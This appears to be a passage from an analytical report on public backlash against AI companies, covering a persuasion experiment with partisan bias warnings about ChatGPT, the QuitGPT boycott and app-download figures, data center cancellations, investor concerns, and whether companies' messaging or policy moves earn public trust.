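Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4, before and after the conversation. Agreement fell by an average of 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 among those who read the shorter partisan warning, and 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. The two warnings reduced persuasion by about 23% and 28%. The general warning about bias made no detectable difference, so people seem to have reacted to the idea that ChatGPT favored their opponents rather than the possibility that it was wrong.

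The fourth group was also less likely to abandon the belief completely (22.1%, compared with 34.4% of the control group). Its members still engaged with the chatbot, writing more and arguing more than the control group. Their general trust in chatbots also fell, but only slightly (*d* = −0.10).

These results matter because politicians already describe chatbots as biased. Trump has often called AI "woke", and in July 2025 he signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Elon Musk has made a similar complaint. The accusation has some basis, since some research finds that chatbots lean left on American political issues. In the control group, which read no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

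Republicans can therefore trust an AI company more than Democrats do while trusting its product less. Weeks after this experiment, Republicans rated OpenAI's reputation higher than Democrats did, even though they were more suspicious of ChatGPT's politics. A Republican may admire OpenAI as a successful American business and still doubt what its chatbot says about immigration.

Companies have tried to answer the accusation with measurements. In November 2025, Anthropic said its latest model scored 94% for political even-handedness (Fortune's *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness'*, 2025). Anthropic rated its own product, which limits how much the score can reassure people who already distrust the company.

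In this experiment, the chatbot argued for the view of most economists, so the warnings helped people keep beliefs that were probably wrong, but the same suspicion would protect them from a chatbot that argued for something false. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only one short conversation with an older model. Someone who has relied on a chatbot for a year might give a brief warning less weight.

### Boycotts and labels

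QuitGPT, the largest consumer campaign against an AI company, asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Activists started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Organizers soon reported more than 17,000 pledges to cancel, a number that TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* calls hard to verify.

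The Pentagon agreement made the campaign much more visible. On 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, compared with a typical daily change of 9% (Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, 2026). One-star reviews in Apple's App Store rose by 775%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States.

A 295% increase means that almost four times as many people uninstalled the app as on the previous day, but it doesn't show how many people did. If one user in 1,000 had uninstalled it the day before, the figure would have risen to about four in 1,000. Some of the people who uninstalled it may have reinstalled it later or kept using the website.

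Estimates of downloads conflict. Tech Newsday, using data from the research firm Sensor Tower, reports that US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% on Saturday 28 February and another 5% on Sunday. Digiday, using data from Similarweb, reports that they rose by almost 4% on Sunday, to about 312,000. Claude's downloads rose by 69% the same day, but to only about 186,000. Claude had been climbing the charts for weeks, since the Super Bowl, when Anthropic mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, so the boycott can't explain all of its growth.

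A supporter wrote in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* that more than a million people had answered the call to quit ChatGPT by March. The organizers have since claimed in QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* that they inspired "millions" to delete it. A million people would have been about one in 900 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. If all of them had been paying subscribers, OpenAI would have lost about 2% of its individual subscriptions.

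The boycott campaign may have influenced Brockman more than it affected OpenAI's sales. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, the industry's largest super PAC. In the autumn of 2026, *The New York Times* reported that he would not give all of it after an intense backlash (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*).

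Duolingo is a similar case. Its "AI-first" announcement in April 2025 brought weeks of angry comments, but the app still had about 40% more daily users that spring than a year earlier. That growth was near the bottom of the company's forecast range, and its chief executive partly blamed the backlash. The anger seems to have slowed Duolingo's growth a little without reversing it.

Experiments suggest that the word "AI" can also put customers off. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) showed people product descriptions that were identical except that some included the term "artificial intelligence". People who saw the term were less willing to buy, apparently because they trusted the product less. The effect was stronger for products where a mistake could be expensive or dangerous, such as medical devices. But participants only said what they would buy, and could not try the product. Customers who find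 that a camera takes better pictures may not care whether it is labeled as AI.

### Anger and use

ChatGPT's use and revenue have grown quickly despite the boycott. In February 2026, it had 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million individual subscribers. By December, it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, from the Chinese site DoNews. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue passed $10 billion, about 50% more than in the second quarter (Webrazzi's *OpenAI'ın üç aylık geliri ilk kez 10 milyar doları aştı*, 2026).

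These figures don't rule out an effect from the backlash, because OpenAI might have grown even faster without it. At the end of November its annualized revenue (a full year's income estimated from recent sales) was about $50 billion, some 20% below the company's target for the quarter (Webrazzi's *OpenAI'ın gelir artışı yavaşladı*, 2026). The backlash is also strongest in the United States, while ChatGPT's users are spread across the world, so growth in India or Brazil could hide a slowdown among Americans.

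Competition is a more likely reason for a shortfall than public anger. Between August 2025 and February 2026, ChatGPT's share of the US market for chatbot apps fell from 57% to 42%, while Google's Gemini gained 12 points and Claude gained 2.5, according to Digiday. Most of this shift happened before the Pentagon agreement, and most of the gain went to another technology giant, not to a company known for defying Trump.

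Business customers also turned to Anthropic, but few abandoned OpenAI. Among organizations that paid for generative AI, the share using Anthropic rose from 29% to 56% in the year to March 2026, while OpenAI's share slipped only slightly, to 84%. At least 40% of these organizations were therefore using both. They may have wanted Claude for particular tasks, such as coding, and had no objection to ChatGPT.

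### Canceled data centers and nervous investors

Public anger has probably hurt AI companies more by stopping data center construction than by driving away customers. Axios (2026) explains that the record number of data center cancellations in early 2026 could become a financial problem for these companies, because each one reduces the computing power available to train models and answer users' questions. Losing a subscriber costs a company perhaps $20 a month, but losing a data center may leave it unable to serve many thousands of subscribers.

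Investors have noticed the backlash. Morgan Stanley analysts called public pushback "a binding constraint", particularly on data centers, and the investment bank Jefferies told clients that the setbacks were "sapping confidence". SpaceX, which owns xAI, warned in its share sale prospectus that if people see AI as too disruptive, this could lead to government restrictions or social unrest that would harm its business.

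The prospectus is weak evidence that SpaceX expects this to happen. Companies list many possible risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. Investors were still putting large sums into AI companies when Axios described these warnings. Axios cites nuclear power as a technology that public protest helped to slow, although electricity demand from AI has revived interest in it.

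### Do the companies deserve trust?

A company can become more popular without becoming more trustworthy. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is good evidence that it meant what it said about surveillance and autonomous weapons, because keeping those limits was expensive. But in the same week it dropped a promise to pause training more powerful models if it could not guarantee their safety. Digiday observes that the public responded to the visible fight, not to "the fine print".

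OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is harder to judge. Altman said it included the same main limits Anthropic had demanded, on domestic surveillance and on human responsibility for the use of force. Critics called him an opportunist because he had supported Anthropic's position shortly before. If Altman's description is accurate, people who switched to Claude over these limits were punishing OpenAI more for bad timing than for a different policy. To check his description, outsiders would need to see the contract and how the military follows it.

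Gary Marcus thinks AI companies have not earned trust. He accuses their leaders of taking "almost zero responsibility" for harms such as fraud, disinformation and fake pornography, which he says were predictable. OpenAI had warned about some of these harms in 2019, so it can't plead ignorance of them. But the warning alone doesn't prove negligence, because a company can foresee a harm, try to prevent it and fail. To support his broader claim that generative AI has done more harm than good, Marcus would also have to count its benefits.

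People may also be right to trust the same company about one thing and not another. Anthropic rejected a military contract on principle and also agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. A general question about whether companies will use AI responsibly can't capture that difference.

### How the companies have responded

Executives at several leading AI companies were surprised when Axios told them about negative polls. Rahul Vohra, whose company sells an email assistant, replied, "We don't really see that." Executives may see little hostility because their customers are people who chose to buy AI.

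Advertising can attract users, as Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign did. Anthropic's app rose from 42nd place into the top ten on Apple's App Store, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. But the campaign worked by criticizing another AI company, so it may have helped Anthropic without improving public opinion of the industry.

Policy proposals address more of the public's complaints. In a 2026 paper, OpenAI raised the possibility of higher corporate taxes and a shorter working week, and at least acknowledged that the gains from AI may go to too few people. However, most of the paper's ideas would need new laws, and OpenAI gives up nothing by suggesting them. The proposals would be more convincing if the company also lobbied for the taxes or gave part of its own shares to the public.

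Payments to communities are easier to check. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, and not to ask towns for property tax breaks. The promise addresses two common complaints, but it may not fully protect households, because a data center can push up wholesale electricity prices even if its owner pays for every new power line. Payments also don't help residents who object to the noise or simply don't want the building.

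Another response came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea. This put them in agreement with most Americans, who already thought AI was moving too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

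Anthropic gave something up by delaying, which is better evidence of sincerity than a speech. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan for new laws as "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established companies to write rules that hold back their competitors. People who distrust AI companies could easily agree with Sacks, and those who fear AI might ask why the companies are still building it. No published survey appears to show whether the calls for a slowdown made the public more trusting.

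### Would better messaging help?

Altman thinks AI needs better marketing. Experiments by Battiston and colleagues and by Brodeur and colleagues give this view some support, because optimistic messages changed some opinions. Some complaints are also mistaken or exaggerated, and companies are entitled to correct them.

Nathaniel Persily points out that many Americans don't expect to be among AI's winners, which suggests that marketing would do little to end the backlash. The Atlantic concludes that an industry hoping to end it by changing its message has misunderstood the problem. On this view, people have heard the promises and don't believe the benefits will reach them.

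The evidence favors Persily's explanation, though nobody has tested it directly. The messages in Battiston and colleagues' experiment had no lasting effect on policy views, and the positive text in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment did not improve opinions of AI as a whole. Wider use has not made AI more popular, so advertisements that explain what it can do probably won't either.

People may respond better to gains they can see, such as lower prices, which mattered a great deal to participants in Magistro and colleagues' experiment. A company that cut its customers' bills, or paid a town enough to lower its taxes, would give people a reason to expect a share of the benefits. Messaging can correct a false belief, such as that data centers consume a large part of the nation's water, but it can't do much to reassure a young accountant who believes, perhaps correctly, that AI will make it harder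 to find a first job.
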